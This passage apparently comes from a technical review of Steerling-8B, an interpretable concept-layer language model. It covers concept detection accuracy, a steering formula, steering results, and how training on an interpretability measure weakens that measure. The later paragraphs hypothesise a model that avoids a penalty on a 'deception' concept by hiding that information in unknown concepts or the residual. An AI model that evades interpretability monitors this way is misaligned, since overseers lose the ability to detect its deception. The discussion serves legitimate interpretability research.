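The announcement of Steerling-8B gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. This means that a chunk with the concept outranks, on average, 96.2% of the chunks without it. For a concept that appears in one chunk in 4,000, about 150 unlabelled chunks would still rank ahead of each labelled one. Some of these may contain the concept but lack the label, but anyone using the detector to find rare concepts would see many false alarms.

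Guide Labs measured all of these results itself. Mistral wrote the tags, named the concepts, and rated the labels, the alignment and the steering, so any consistent error in its judgments could affect every stage. On small samples, people rated the labels slightly higher than Mistral did, which suggests its label ratings were not too lenient. Since the weights are public, other researchers can repeat the tests with different judges.

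### Steering with a concept's own direction

Steering means changing what a model writes by editing its hidden states. To make Steerling-8B write about a concept $c$, a program adds the concept's direction at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma\, e_c, \qquad e_c = \frac{K_c}{\|K_c\|}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\tau}{\max_y e_c^{T}W_y}$$

The formula for $\gamma$ makes the strength comparable between concepts. If a step of length 1 raises the top token's logit by 2 for one concept and by 0.5 for another, the second concept gets a step four times as long.

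To suppress a concept, the program subtracts the direction and also lowers the logits of the tokens the concept favours. It leaves the other tokens alone, because subtracting a concept completely would raise every logit that the concept normally lowers. When Guide Labs suppressed a publishing concept by subtracting it completely, unrelated words such as "problem" became more likely.

After pretraining, Steerling-8B did not respond well to injected concept directions, although a model built around concepts should. For about a third of concepts, the concept's unit stayed near zero however strong the injection was. Guide Labs attributes this to the model never having received injected directions during training.

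It therefore added four short training phases with labels for individual tokens. In these phases, the program injects a concept's direction at tokens that express it. One loss, $-\ln k_c$, decreases as the concept's unit becomes more active. Another decreases as the model gives more probability to the concept's high-lift words.

In the test, the model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens. Mistral then rated the text from 0 to 2 on how clearly it expressed the concept and how well it read. The results cover 72 randomly chosen concepts. "Prompting" means naming and describing the concept in the prompt.

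| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Even after special training, steering only matched what a plain prompt had achieved on the earlier, weaker model. Steering expressed the concept more strongly, but the text read much worse. It may still be useful where a prompt is unreliable, for example when a user tries to override the prompt.

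Successful steering is also weaker evidence about the concept layer than a successful correction in an ordinary bottleneck. The program changes the transformer's hidden states, so the effect can reach the output through the known concepts, the unknown ones or the residual.

### Training on the signal people want to read

A general objection to putting any measure of interpretability into the loss is that it makes a good score harder to interpret. If a model has never trained on the measure, a good score is evidence about how the model works. But when training rewards the score, the model can improve it either by working in a more understandable way or by satisfying the measure while the important computation happens elsewhere. Both lower the loss, so the score alone doesn't show which happened.

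The second possibility is plausible for Steerling-8B because it has three unknown concepts for every known one, a residual, and 32 transformer layers that no one has labelled. Suppose it recommends a company's shares because the training text contained many advertisements for them. The concept layer would show "finance" and "risk", just as it would if the recommendation came from a sound analysis. Each concept works as a list of words, so its contribution shows what the model is about to write about but may reveal little about why. Guide Labs partly accepts this, saying that the model as a whole is not transparent and claiming only that it can be used to answer specified questions about its outputs.

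The steering phases show how training a model to behave in a certain way can make that behaviour weaker evidence. Before these phases, a unit that became active when someone injected its concept would have suggested that the model treats the unit and the concept as the same thing. Afterwards, the same response mainly shows that the training worked. Known concept alignment has a similar problem, because rewarding high-lift words pushes the model towards the words the judge looks for. But alignment was already 3.73 after pretraining, when no loss had directly rewarded it, and rose only to 3.77. The score of 3.73 is therefore one of the stronger results in the report.

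The best reply to the objection is that leaving a signal out of training does not make it trustworthy. For example, probes can find tense in networks that did not need it for their task. Whether a signal can be trusted depends on which behaviour the loss rewards. Steerling-8B's concept loss rewards the model for reporting concepts that are in the text, according to labels that existed before the model did, so hiding a concept that is present, such as "finance", does not reduce that loss.

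This reply no longer works if training penalizes a concept. Suppose a developer lowers the reward whenever a "deception" unit is active. The model could avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving people, but also by carrying the same information in an unknown concept or the residual. Guide Labs suggests similar training for future work, with rewards that depend on which concepts a model uses to reach its decisions.

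A developer could check whether a punished concept has moved by training new probes to find it in the unknown part and the residual. Ismail and colleagues ran a related test on their earlier models, without punishing any concept. At every model size, probes detected concepts better from the concept layer than from the residual. This shows that most of the information was in the concept layer, but the weaker signal in the residual could still be enough for the model to use.
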